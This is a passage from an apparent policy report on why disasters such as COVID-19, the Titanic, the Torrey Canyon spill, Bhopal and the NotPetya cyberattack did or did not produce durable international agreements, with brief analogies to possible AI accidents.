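In late 2019 WHO's power to use unofficial sources worked as intended. Its staff noticed a statement on the Wuhan health authority's website on December 31 and asked China for details the next day. But Chinese officials did not confirm that the disease was spreading between people until January 20. WHO declared an emergency on January 30, and many governments took little notice until March.

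European Council president Charles Michel proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. WHO's members set up a body to negotiate one in December 2021, as IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* recounts. They planned to adopt the text in May 2024 but could not reach a consensus in time, according to Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025*. They had agreed on many passages by then, but a draft WHO circulated that month records their working principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

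Members did amend the International Health Regulations at the same meeting, adding a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". WHO (2025) defines this as an international emergency that needs a stronger coordinated response and is caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The amendments also created a committee of governments to oversee implementation and a mechanism to coordinate funding. They took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. The United States had proposed the first amendments in January 2022, but under a new president it rejected the adopted version in July 2025.

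WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. The text ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) commits governments to plan for pandemics, watch for new diseases and support vaccine production in more countries. Many of these duties apply only "subject to the availability of resources" or in line with national law. Companies and governments would share technology on terms they willingly accept. A body set up to encourage compliance could make recommendations but not punish anyone.

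### The missing annex

The agreement leaves its most contested subject, Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), to an annex. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which companies need to develop vaccines, tests and treatments. In return, manufacturers that joined the system would sign binding contracts with WHO. During a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of its production as it left the factory. It would donate at least half of that share and offer WHO the rest at affordable prices.

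Article 31 allows countries to sign only after WHO's members have adopted this annex. Third World Network (2025), an advocacy group that supports developing countries in the talks, notes that the annex is an integral part of the agreement, so a government that signed earlier would be accepting the text before its central bargain was settled. Developing countries have another reason to want this order, since access to pathogens is one of the few things they can withhold. If they accepted new surveillance duties first, they would have less to bargain with. Richer governments want to know what their companies will owe.

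Indonesia used this bargaining power in 2007. It stopped sharing most of its avian influenza samples because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework under which manufacturers promise vaccines or other benefits and pay towards preparedness. The framework applies only to influenza viruses with pandemic potential, so it did not cover COVID-19.

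During COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Developing countries felt cut off from supplies (Taipei Times, 2025), and this grievance has shaped the negotiations ever since.

The two main proposals for the annex differ over who would control the pathogens. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), the Africa Group wants countries to keep their samples and raw data and give access through a network of national and regional institutions. Users would accept legal obligations at an early stage. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer different forms of access. Both proposals include binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, and permanent identifiers for tracing a sample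 and any data derived from it.

They also disagree about when the contracts should apply. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would tie access to benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full obligations on early research regardless of who was doing it or whether it led to a product. They argued that this would slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to get pathogens elsewhere. The objection has some merit, because a sequence is hard to withhold from anyone once a scientist has posted it online. Pakistan answered in November 2026 that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

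Many developed countries want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Others want to assess the risk first, because a new virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people. Developing countries also want vaccines and treatments during smaller outbreaks and international emergencies. Some developed countries want access to the pathogens that cause such outbreaks but have not agreed to provide benefits before a full pandemic emergency.

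The annex was due in May 2026, but on May 22 WHO's members extended the deadline to May 2027. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not settled the text, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits in November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan three more rounds between January and March 2027. Once the annex is finished, 60 countries must ratify the pandemic agreement before it enters into force, which is very unlikely to happen before 2028.

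Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who now co-chairs the talks, warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who began them. Delay is probably harder on small delegations. Some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the original negotiations, while many African countries had one or two and relied on each other's expertise.

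### What the American departure removed

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO lost its largest government funder and cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. It also lost much of its routine cooperation with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had long supplied staff and laboratory expertise.

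The departure matters even more for the annex, because the United States is home to several of the largest makers of vaccines and treatments. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government would have no duty under the agreement to encourage them. In a pandemic, the government could keep their products at home without breaching the agreement. The other members may have found it easier to reach a consensus in 2025 without American negotiators, but the system they are building would cover less of the world's supply of vaccines and treatments.

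The United States has also opposed nonbinding statements. On September 25, 2026, it and a few other countries blocked consensus on a symbolic UN declaration on pandemics. The American delegate complained of "divisive ideologies" and of references to the unfinished annex (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*). The General Assembly adopted the declaration on October 12 by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel opposed (allAfrica, 2026, *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus*).

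### Why the largest shock led to so little

Competition for vaccines best explains the delay, because the annex covers who gets vaccines and on what terms. Chernobyl's neighbours all wanted earlier warning, and warning one country took nothing from another. Vaccines, by contrast, were scarce in 2021, so each dose a rich country kept was one another country went without. Because of the pandemic, most governments believed they needed a better system, but each also saw how much it might have to give up.

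The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 damaged WHO's relations with Washington more than it damaged the text of the Pandemic Agreement. In June 2025 a WHO expert group found that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but China had not supplied the information needed to rule out a laboratory accident. Soviet frankness after Chernobyl, by contrast, had made it easier to agree on what to fix. The Trump administration blames a Chinese laboratory, and its order to leave WHO cited the organisation's handling of the pandemic. Still, China and most other countries accepted the agreement without settling the origin of the virus, so the dispute cannot explain why the annex is late.

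COVID-19's slow onset is a weaker explanation. It may have prevented governments from sharing a moment of alarm, and it certainly meant that officials were still dealing with the disease when the treaty talks began. But SARS also spread over months, and Allied planners designed the United Nations during a six-year war. A long emergency can give people time to draft agreements, but in 2020 and 2021 health ministries had too few staff to do so, and their governments were competing for the same supplies.

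Backlash affected what the agreement could contain and who would join it. Most people who live through a nuclear accident blame the reactor or its operators. After COVID-19, many people blamed governments for closing schools and requiring vaccination, and some feared that WHO would impose such measures next time. Article 22 of the agreement therefore denies WHO any authority to order lockdowns, vaccination mandates or travel bans. Italy still supported neither the agreement nor the 2024 amendments, and told the UN in September 2026 that they expanded WHO's role at the expense of national sovereignty. An AI accident could cause a similar reaction if governments responded by shutting down services that millions of people relied on.

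SARS and COVID-19 also differed in how much preparation WHO had done and how much the new rules would demand. In 2003 WHO already had a revision in progress, and the main new duty was to report. In 2020 it had a benefit-sharing arrangement for influenza but none for other diseases, and extending it would require companies to give up part of their output. Both differences made agreement easier after SARS, so these cases cannot show which mattered more. Governments adopted the 2024 amendments after the same pandemic and backlash, within two and a half years of starting the treaty talks. The amendments built on existing rules, required much less of manufacturers and did not need 60 ratifications, which suggests that the rules' demands and legal form mattered a good deal.

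### The five tests

| Arrangement | Obligations | Standing body | Participation | Use | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Partial: many countries report outbreaks but neglect other duties | Pass, through WHO | Pass for most of their history, weaker since the United States left WHO | Pass | Pass |
| Funds and programmes after Ebola | Fail, as they are mostly voluntary | Pass, mainly through WHO | Pass at first | Pass, though the World Bank's bonds paid late | Mixed: WHO's fund continues, but the bonds ended |
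| Amendments to the Regulations, 2024 | Too early to judge | Pass, through WHO | Partial: the United States rejected them | Too early to judge | Cannot be judged before 2034 |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | None in force | Planned, through WHO | Fail so far, as nobody can sign | None | Cannot be judged before 2035 |

The 2005 Regulations clearly pass the test for use, since WHO declared eight international emergencies under them between 2009 and 2024. They fall short on obligations because reporting an outbreak can still badly harm the country that reports it. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

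## Shipping disasters: the Titanic and the Torrey Canyon

The unfinished Pandemic Agreement may still recover, because governments have revived stalled treaties before. The first convention on safety at sea, signed after the Titanic sank in 1912, never took effect, and the main convention on pollution from ships had only three members three years after its adoption. Their successors now cover about 99 per cent of the world's merchant shipping, and later accidents were a major reason for that.

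### The Titanic and the 1914 convention

The Titanic hit an iceberg on the night of April 14, 1912, and about 1,500 of the 2,224 people on board died. Its lifeboats had room for 1,178. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings* (2012), that capacity was well above the legal minimum, because British rules from 1894 set one standard for all ships over 10,000 tons, and the Titanic was more than four times that size.

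Part of the response to the Titanic needed no treaty. Within weeks of the sinking, the US Navy assigned two cruisers to look for icebergs near the shipping lanes, and in 1913 the Revenue Cutter Service, the forerunner of the Coast Guard, took over the work.

In November 1913 delegates from 13 countries met in London, and on January 20, 1914, they signed the first Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) convention. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board, emergency drills, regular inspections and radio equipment, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. It was due to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War began before then. Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified it, and Britain reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the war ended.

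The ice patrol went ahead anyway. Eleven days after the signing, Britain asked the United States, on behalf of several governments, to start the patrol at once and divide the cost among the 13 countries. President Wilson agreed in February. The patrol stopped during parts of both world wars but still operates, and the U.S. Coast Guard wrote in 2012 that no ship heeding its warnings had ever struck an iceberg. The patrol survived more easily than the rest of the convention because one country already had the ships and the others only had to contribute money, whereas the lifeboat rules needed each government to impose costs on its own shipping companies, preferably at the same time as everyone else.

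Governments returned to the 1914 convention after the war and adopted a new version in 1929 that kept many of its requirements. The new version entered into force in 1933, 21 years after the Titanic sank. The United States ratified it only in 1936, after a fire on the liner Morro Castle killed more than 130 people off New Jersey. Further versions followed in 1948, 1960 and 1974, and each took four to six years to enter into force.

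### The Torrey Canyon

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly and lost about 119,000 tonnes of oil, which fouled beaches in Britain and France. The ship sailed under the Liberian flag and had grounded outside British waters, so British officials were unsure what they could lawfully do. They eventually had the wreck bombed to burn off the oil, then had trouble recovering money from the owner.

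By the time of the Torrey Canyon spill, shipping already had a standing body, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Governments had agreed to create it in 1948, although its founding treaty took ten years to enter into force. It held an extraordinary meeting in May 1967, within two months of the spill, according to MarineLink.

Two conventions followed in 1969. One allows a country to act against a ship on the high seas that threatens its coast with serious oil pollution. The other makes a tanker's owner liable for pollution damage, up to a limit, even if no one proves negligence. It also requires owners of all but small tankers to insure against that liability. Some delegates thought the limit too low, so in 1971 governments added a fund, paid for by companies that receive oil by sea, to cover larger claims.

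Members raised these limits after later spills. Charlebois (2012), in *History of Key Conventions*, links one increase to the 1999 sinking of the tanker Erika off France, and the creation of a further fund to the 2002 sinking of the Prestige off Spain. For countries that joined, the further fund raised the available compensation to about $1.15 billion.

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, or MARPOL, took longer, and governments adopted it in November 1973. It covered oil, chemicals, sewage and garbage, and much of it dealt with routine pollution rather than shipwrecks. Tanker crews regularly washed out their tanks with seawater and pumped the oily mixture overboard, which put more oil into the sea than accidents did. The Torrey Canyon had drawn attention to oil in the sea, and specialists used that attention to deal with this larger source.

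### How later accidents revived MARPOL

MARPOL could enter into force only after 15 countries with at least half the world's merchant tonnage had joined. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all signed it in 1974, subject to ratification. But by the end of 1976 the only members were Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia, according to ECOLEX's treaty database entry, *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships*. Their tiny merchant fleets added little toward the tonnage requirement.

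The IAEA's *IMCO*, a 1979 account of the shipping organisation under its old name, attributes the delay to technical problems. The chemical rules were a large part of the problem because a country that joined had to accept them together with the oil rules, and so had to give its ports somewhere to put chemical waste.

In the winter of 1976–77 a series of tankers had accidents, several of them in or near American waters. The best known, the Argo Merchant, broke up off Nantucket but spilled far less oil than the Torrey Canyon. President Jimmy Carter called for stricter tanker rules, and American officials warned other governments that the United States might impose its own. The warning was believable because, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1976), the country was already applying parts of the unratified convention to foreign tankers entering its ports.

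The organisation convened a conference in February 1978, only ten months after the first request for one. The delegates agreed in twelve days on a protocol that absorbed the 1973 convention, so that countries could join both in one step. They postponed the chemical rules for at least three years, which removed the main obstacle to joining. They also made the oil rules stricter, requiring many more new tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater and so keep it from mixing with oil. The combined treaty entered into force on October 2, 1983, sixteen years after the Torrey Canyon spill.

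IMO's *History of MARPOL* attributes the protocol to the accidents of 1976–77. Charlebois credits the Amoco Cadiz, which spilled 223,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany, but that spill can't have been the cause because the ship ran aground in March 1978, a month after the conference. It may still have encouraged governments to ratify the protocol.

This sequence fits Kingdon's model better than the idea that larger shocks cause larger changes. The accidents of 1976–77 were each smaller than the Torrey Canyon, but by then a full text existed and officials knew which part of it was keeping countries from joining. The American threat may have mattered as much as the accidents, since shipowners would rather build to one set of rules than to several. Without the accidents, though, Washington would have had less reason to make that threat.

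Governments adopted a convention on liability for spills of chemicals and other hazardous cargoes in 1996 and amended it in 2010 to make ratification easier, but it was still not in force when Charlebois wrote in 2012. No chemical spill had attracted nearly as much attention as the big oil spills.

### Why most shipowners comply

The conventions also changed how governments update the rules. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the members had accepted it, and the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention* says it became clear that amendments would never take effect within a reasonable time. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, under which a technical amendment that members have adopted takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half of the world's tonnage, object first. A government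 that does nothing is therefore bound by the amendment, whereas under the nuclear safety convention its inaction helps to block one.

Tacit acceptance also offers a rare test of Baumgartner and Jones's claim about friction. Governments replaced the whole convention four times between 1914 and 1974. Since tacit acceptance made amendments easier, they have changed it often in small steps and never replaced it, as the theory predicts when friction falls.

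Enforcement begins with the country where a ship is registered, which must certify that the ship meets the rules. This is weak by itself because owners can choose a country with lax checks. Port state control partly compensates for this. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, explains that a member may inspect a foreign ship in its ports if it has clear grounds to think the ship falls short, and inspectors can keep an unsafe ship in port until the owner repairs it. Members must also hold ships from non-member countries to MARPOL's standards, so an owner gains little by registering in a non-member country. In 1982, after the Amoco Cadiz spill, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections.

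Port inspection works much better for enforcing rules about equipment than rules about conduct. Earlier oil treaties mostly limited what a crew could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching. An inspector can easily check whether a tanker has segregated ballast tanks, and once they are installed the crew has far less oily water to discharge.

Private companies do much of the remaining work. Classification societies set technical standards for hulls and machinery and check that ships meet them, and many governments also authorise them to carry out official inspections. An owner whose ship loses its classification will struggle to find insurance or customers. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, about nine in ten ocean-going ships get their liability insurance from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual associations of shipowners. The clubs share their largest claims, so each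 has a financial interest in the condition of ships the others insure.

These checks can fail. Shipowners pay the classification societies that inspect their ships, and a French court convicted the society that had certified the Erika for its role in the disaster. Since 2022, hundreds of mostly old tankers have carried sanctioned oil, much of it Russian, often with doubtful insurance and away from the ports with the strictest inspectors. Port inspection and insurance have much less effect on owners who can find buyers without passing strict inspections or carrying reliable insurance.

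### How much the rules reduced oil spills

ITOPF, a non-profit that represents most of the world's tanker owners, has counted spills since 1970. The figures below come from its *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026), which defines a large spill as one of more than 700 tonnes.

| Period | Large spills per year | Oil lost in spills of 7 tonnes or more (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 24.5 | 3,195,000 |
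| 1980s | 9.4 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 7.7 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 3.2 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 1.8 | 164,000 |
| 2020 to 2025 | 2.3 | 42,000 |

The fall is more impressive because tankers now carry more oil than in the 1970s. But its timing doesn't closely match that of the treaties. Large spills dropped from 32 in 1979 to 4 in 1982, before MARPOL was in force and while a recession was shrinking the oil trade. Some owners had already begun building to the new standards, so the treaty may have caused part of the drop. After it took effect, however, large spills stayed at about ten a year from 1984 to 1994.

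The next big drop, to an average of 4.5 a year over the following decade, is easier to connect to rules. After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, Congress required tankers in American waters to have double hulls, and in 1992 IMO's members amended MARPOL to require them on new tankers worldwide. They also introduced tougher surveys for old single-hulled tankers. ITOPF reports that the share of spills caused by hull failure fell sharply after the 1990s, which is consistent with those surveys working. Satellite navigation also spread in those years, and oil companies that feared huge damages became pickier about the ships they hired. I would guess the rules account for much of the decline since the mid-1990s and rather less of the earlier one, but these totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

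The counts also leave out the pollution MARPOL was mainly meant to stop. They cover accidents, but most of the oil that tankers once put into the sea came from washing their tanks. According to Our World in Data's *Track oil spills from tankers since the 1970s* (2026), the counts also exclude spills caused by acts of war and spills from pipelines, offshore platforms and the fuel tanks of other ships. The improvement has levelled off, and the six large spills in 2024 were the most in any year since 1997.

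### Cheap rules for powerful states

A sceptic could reply that none of this burdened a great power much. SOLAS and MARPOL both exempt warships. Shipping companies bear the expense and can pass much of it on to customers. Since their competitors face the same rules, no country loses ground to a rival. In the late 1970s, so many tankers lay idle that some shipowning countries even welcomed rules that reduced how much oil each ship could carry.

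I think this is mostly right, and a more recent dispute supports it. In October 2025, IMO members were due to vote on a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States opposed the plan and threatened its supporters with port fees and visa restrictions, and the members postponed the decision. Tacit acceptance could not help because it treats silence as consent only after members have adopted an amendment.

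Still, a safety rule can stall even when governments have little to lose from it. Requiring lifeboats for everyone threatened no government's security in 1914, but a treaty with that requirement didn't enter into force until 1933. Some rules were also expensive for the industry. The double-hull rules eventually forced owners to scrap or convert single-hulled tankers that could otherwise have kept trading.

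### The five tests

The 1914 convention did not produce durable governance because it never bound any country, but the ice patrol it endorsed still runs, and current SOLAS members must provide for it. MARPOL and the 1974 version of SOLAS are better examples of durable governance than anything governments created after the nuclear accidents or the pandemics.

SOLAS and MARPOL easily pass the survival test, as both have been in force for more than 40 years. They also pass the participation test. The National Archives counts 168 countries in SOLAS, and IMO's *Pollution Prevention* puts MARPOL's coverage at 99 per cent of merchant tonnage. IMO meets the test for a standing body. It charges members mainly by the size of their registered fleets, so Panama and Liberia pay more than most rich countries, and no government can damage IMO by withholding dues as much as the United States can damage the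 UN.

Inspectors use the conventions every day, and members keep amending them after accidents, as they did after the cruise ship Costa Concordia capsized in 2012. Most owners meet their obligations, partly because a ship without valid certificates is hard to insure or hire out, but some countries poorly supervise the ships registered with them. Since 2016 IMO has had to audit how its members carry out their duties, although it can't punish those that do poorly.

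## Disasters with little international result: Bhopal and the NotPetya cyberattack

Nearly every shock described so far eventually led to at least one working international arrangement, which makes disasters seem more likely to produce such arrangements than they are. People tend to find these cases by starting from a treaty and looking back for its cause. If ten out of a hundred serious disasters led to treaties, someone who studied only those treaties would find a disaster behind each one and might conclude that disasters reliably produce treaties.

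The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal and the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack both did great damage but led to few international rules. Severe harm is therefore not enough to produce such rules, and comparing them with similar events helps identify what was missing. We can't use these two cases to estimate how often disasters fail to change policy, because we chose them for their outcome.

### The gas leak and its victims

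On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, and reacted with the methyl isocyanate inside. The refrigeration that should have slowed the reaction had been off for months, and the tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service. Poisonous gas drifted over crowded neighbourhoods nearby while people slept. It reached around half a million people, according to Amnesty International's *Clouds of injustice* (2004).

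Estimates of the death toll differ widely. Rediff's *Did Bhopal tragedy claim 22,917 lives?* (2011) gives the Indian Council of Medical Research's figure of 2,500 deaths by 1985 and the state government's total of 5,295. The state's total is close to the number of successful compensation claims for deaths. According to the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster*, families filed some 15,000 of these claims and the government accepted just over 5,000. The group, which campaigns for the victims, adds that some families died together, leaving nobody to make a claim.

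Amnesty's own estimate, reported in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, was 7,000 to 10,000 deaths in the immediate aftermath and at least 15,000 more between 1985 and 2003. The later total is less certain because deaths from lasting illness are much harder to attribute to the gas than deaths in the first days. But even the lowest of these figures is about eighty times the number of deaths at Chernobyl in the first three months.

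### What changed after Bhopal

The strongest reforms were national. India passed a general environmental law in 1986 and tightened its factory law the next year. In August 1985, a smaller leak at another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital and showed American voters that a chemical accident could happen to them too. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. The act requires companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they store and to report their toxic releases every year, and the government publishes the release figures.

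The chemical industry started the Responsible Care programme in Canada in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promise to improve safety and to talk to people who live near their plants. Like the American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, the companies feared that one firm's accident would damage them all. But the American association did not require outside certification until the 2000s, whereas the nuclear operators inspected each other from early on.

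The long dispute over compensation was about which company was responsible and which country's courts should decide. Union Carbide, the American company that owned just over half of the Indian firm running the plant, blamed sabotage by a worker and argued that the Indian firm had been in charge. The Indian government, which had given itself the sole right to represent the victims, sued in New York, but in 1986 a federal judge sent the case to India. The two sides settled in 1989 for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had asked for and less than $1,000 for each person exposed.

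An Indian court convicted seven of the Indian firm's employees in 2010, all Indian nationals. Amnesty International (2021) complains that the American parent company never faced the criminal charges and that Dow Chemical, which bought the parent in 2001, has done nothing to make it face them.

The main worldwide treaty on industrial accidents like Bhopal is the International Labour Organization's *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993). It requires employers to identify dangerous installations and prepare for emergencies. Under a short part on exporting countries, a government that bans a process at home because it could cause a major accident must make that information available to countries that import the process. The convention does not make a parent company liable for a foreign subsidiary.

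Only 19 countries have ratified the *Convention concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents*, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The United States, China, Germany and Japan have not, and India joined only in 2008.

### A fire that killed nobody

On November 1, 1986, a chemical warehouse burned down near Basel, Switzerland. Firefighters' water washed tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine. The pesticides killed fish for hundreds of kilometres downstream, in France, Germany and the Netherlands, but no people died.

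In March 1992, European governments adopted a Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents. Members must identify plants where an accident could harm a neighbouring country, tell that neighbour about them, and warn it quickly if an accident happens. The convention took effect in 2000 and now has about forty members. Its drafters had several advantages. The European Community had regulated hazardous plants since 1982, after an accident at Seveso in Italy, and the Rhine countries already had a joint commission to protect the river. Chernobyl's fallout had also crossed their borders only months before the fire.

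Although Bhopal was a far worse disaster, the Sandoz fire contributed to a stronger treaty, probably because the Dutch could not protect their stretch of the Rhine without Swiss cooperation. India, like every other country, could make its own plants safer without another country's consent. Governments with strong regulators had little need of a treaty, though one would have helped those with weak regulators.

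Only the liability of foreign parent companies needed a treaty, and rich and poor countries had conflicting interests on it. UN negotiators began drafting a code of conduct for multinational companies in the late 1970s and gave up in 1992. In Kingdon's model, this would be a case where a proposal existed but the politics were unfavourable, since the governments whose companies would have borne the cost were also the most powerful in the talks. Even European governments were divided over liability. They adopted a protocol on it in 2003, but too few ratified it for it to enter into force.

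The victims had almost no way to change this. They were mostly poor, they could not vote in the United States, and an American court had declined to hear their case. Their own government wanted foreign investment and waited fifteen years to ratify the ILO convention. If a foreign company's AI product caused an accident in one poor country, the victims could be in much the same position.

### How NotPetya spread

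The NotPetya cyberattack crossed borders within hours. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence got into the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm. About 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used the firm's program to pay their taxes. The hackers hid malicious code in the program's updates and released it on June 27, 2017.

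NotPetya combined two tools, EternalBlue and Mimikatz. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret for five years, until an unidentified group stole the tool and leaked it. Mimikatz collected passwords from a computer's memory, so the attack could also spread to machines whose owners had fixed the flaw. NotPetya demanded a ransom, but paying it would not have recovered the victims' files.

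NotPetya spread to foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices. It paralysed 17 of the 76 ports managed by the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk rebuilt its network from the only remaining copy of a crucial server, which survived because a power cut had happened to disconnect the company's office in Ghana during the attack.

The common estimate of the total damage is $10 billion, which Steinberg and colleagues attribute to a White House assessment. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) covers part of that damage in more detail. Eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion, and the study estimates that their customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. Some of those customers' sales presumably went to competitors, so the net loss was smaller, but the study also leaves out Ukrainian firms, hospitals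 and government agencies. The $10 billion figure is therefore reasonable only as an order of magnitude.

### Blame without an admission

NotPetya meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than COVID-19 does, because it was sudden and officials learned of it when the public did. But governments took almost eight months to say publicly who had done it. On February 15, 2018, Britain blamed the Russian military, which its cyber security agency judged "almost certainly" responsible, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The White House issued a statement within hours, promising "international consequences". Russia denied responsibility and called the accusations "Russophobic", as VentureBeat's *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* reported.

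NotPetya led mostly to sanctions, starting with the United States in March 2018. In July 2020 the European Union first used its new powers to punish cyberattacks, sanctioning a Russian military intelligence unit among others. That October, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers, none of whom has stood trial.

The attribution of NotPetya was therefore convincing enough for allies to act together, but not enough to start negotiations. Soviet frankness after Chernobyl let foreign experts discuss how to prevent another accident, but a government that denies an attack can't discuss preventing the next one without appearing to confess. At Bhopal, nobody doubted which plant the gas had come from, but the dispute over who should pay still lasted for decades.

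### Why states kept their cyber weapons

Russia had proposed a binding treaty in 1998. According to Nye's *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (2022), the United States saw it as an attempt to limit American capabilities and thought it would be impossible to verify. The security analyst James Lewis agrees in RUSI's *UN Norms* that Russia wanted to constrain the United States in a technology where Russia was far behind. Gromyko's 1946 offer to ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement later had a similar purpose.

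Governments instead agreed on voluntary norms. In 2015 a UN group of experts from about twenty countries listed eleven, including one against damaging critical infrastructure. NotPetya violated that norm less than two years later.

The next UN group of experts had already broken up without agreement on June 23, 2017, four days before the attack. Markoff (2017), speaking for the United States in *Explanation of Position*, blamed a few participants for refusing to discuss how the laws of war and self-defence apply to cyberattacks. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* identifies them as Cuba and, reportedly, Russia and China. These governments objected that such a discussion would not fit a message of peaceful settlement. They may also have worried that it would justify American retaliation.

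The two camps remained divided after NotPetya, and in late 2018 they disagreed even about where to talk. Russia proposed a working group open to every country, while the United States wanted another small group of experts. A UN committee approved both, the Russian proposal by 109 votes to 45 and the American one by 139 to 11, according to CADE's *UN General Assembly decides to continue GGE and establish an open-ended group*. The UN has 193 members, so at least 55 voted for both. For more than a year the two groups worked in parallel on largely the same questions.

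The dispute about the forum delayed the talks but probably didn't decide the outcome, because no major power wanted to give up its weapons. The American decision to keep the Windows flaw secret for five years illustrates how much governments value these tools. Lewis thinks that perhaps fifty countries now have offensive capabilities and that no major power will agree to stop using them. Cyber operations also depend on surprise, so governments can't announce them in advance as they do military exercises. Lewis calls outside inspection "technically difficult and politically unacceptable". Even a narrow promise by China and the United States in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets collapsed within months, by Lewis's account.

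Lewis puts most weight on a different reason, that cyberattacks do not threaten any country's existence. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments into years of talks, while NotPetya did not frighten any government that much. This is plausible, though fear alone did not settle much in 1963 either, since the superpowers kept testing nuclear weapons underground.

### Norms, a directory and the Paris Call

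In November 2018 France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of nine principles that governments, companies and charities can endorse. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China never have. The Paris Call was a symbolic response because it changed nobody's obligations or budget.

The UN talks achieved a little more. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, highlights a directory of diplomats and technical experts, set up in May 2024, that governments can use to contact each other about cyber incidents. In July 2025 governments also agreed on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, with a first review due in 2031. Meyer welcomes the forum but admits that states often break the eleven norms, for example by planting malware in each other's power grids.

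The forum held its first substantive session in July 2026. Several delegations warned that AI makes attacks faster and helps less skilled groups carry them out, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reported that Russia again asked for legally binding agreements. These arrangements grew out of talks that began long before 2017, and NotPetya was at most one of many incidents behind them.

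### A treaty about criminals

In December 2024 the UN did adopt a binding convention on cybercrime, which also began as a Russian proposal. Countries that join must outlaw acts such as hacking and fraud, and help each other collect evidence and extradite suspects.

This works only if the government where the hackers live wants to catch them. According to Western governments, Russian officers carried out NotPetya on their government's orders. Russia would not prosecute them, and its constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. The convention asks states to police criminals but does not restrict their armed forces or spies, which is largely why so many governments could accept it.

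The UN cybercrime convention may still take years to enter into force. By December 4, 2026, 96 countries had signed it, but only three of the necessary 40 had ratified it, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The United States has not signed. Russia, which asked the UN for the treaty, plans to ratify it with reservations because it disagrees with some provisions of the final text, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

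### The five tests

Sanctions and the American disclosure law are national or regional measures, so the tests do not apply to them. The European convention is included for comparison.

| Arrangement | Obligations | Standing body | Participation | Use | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
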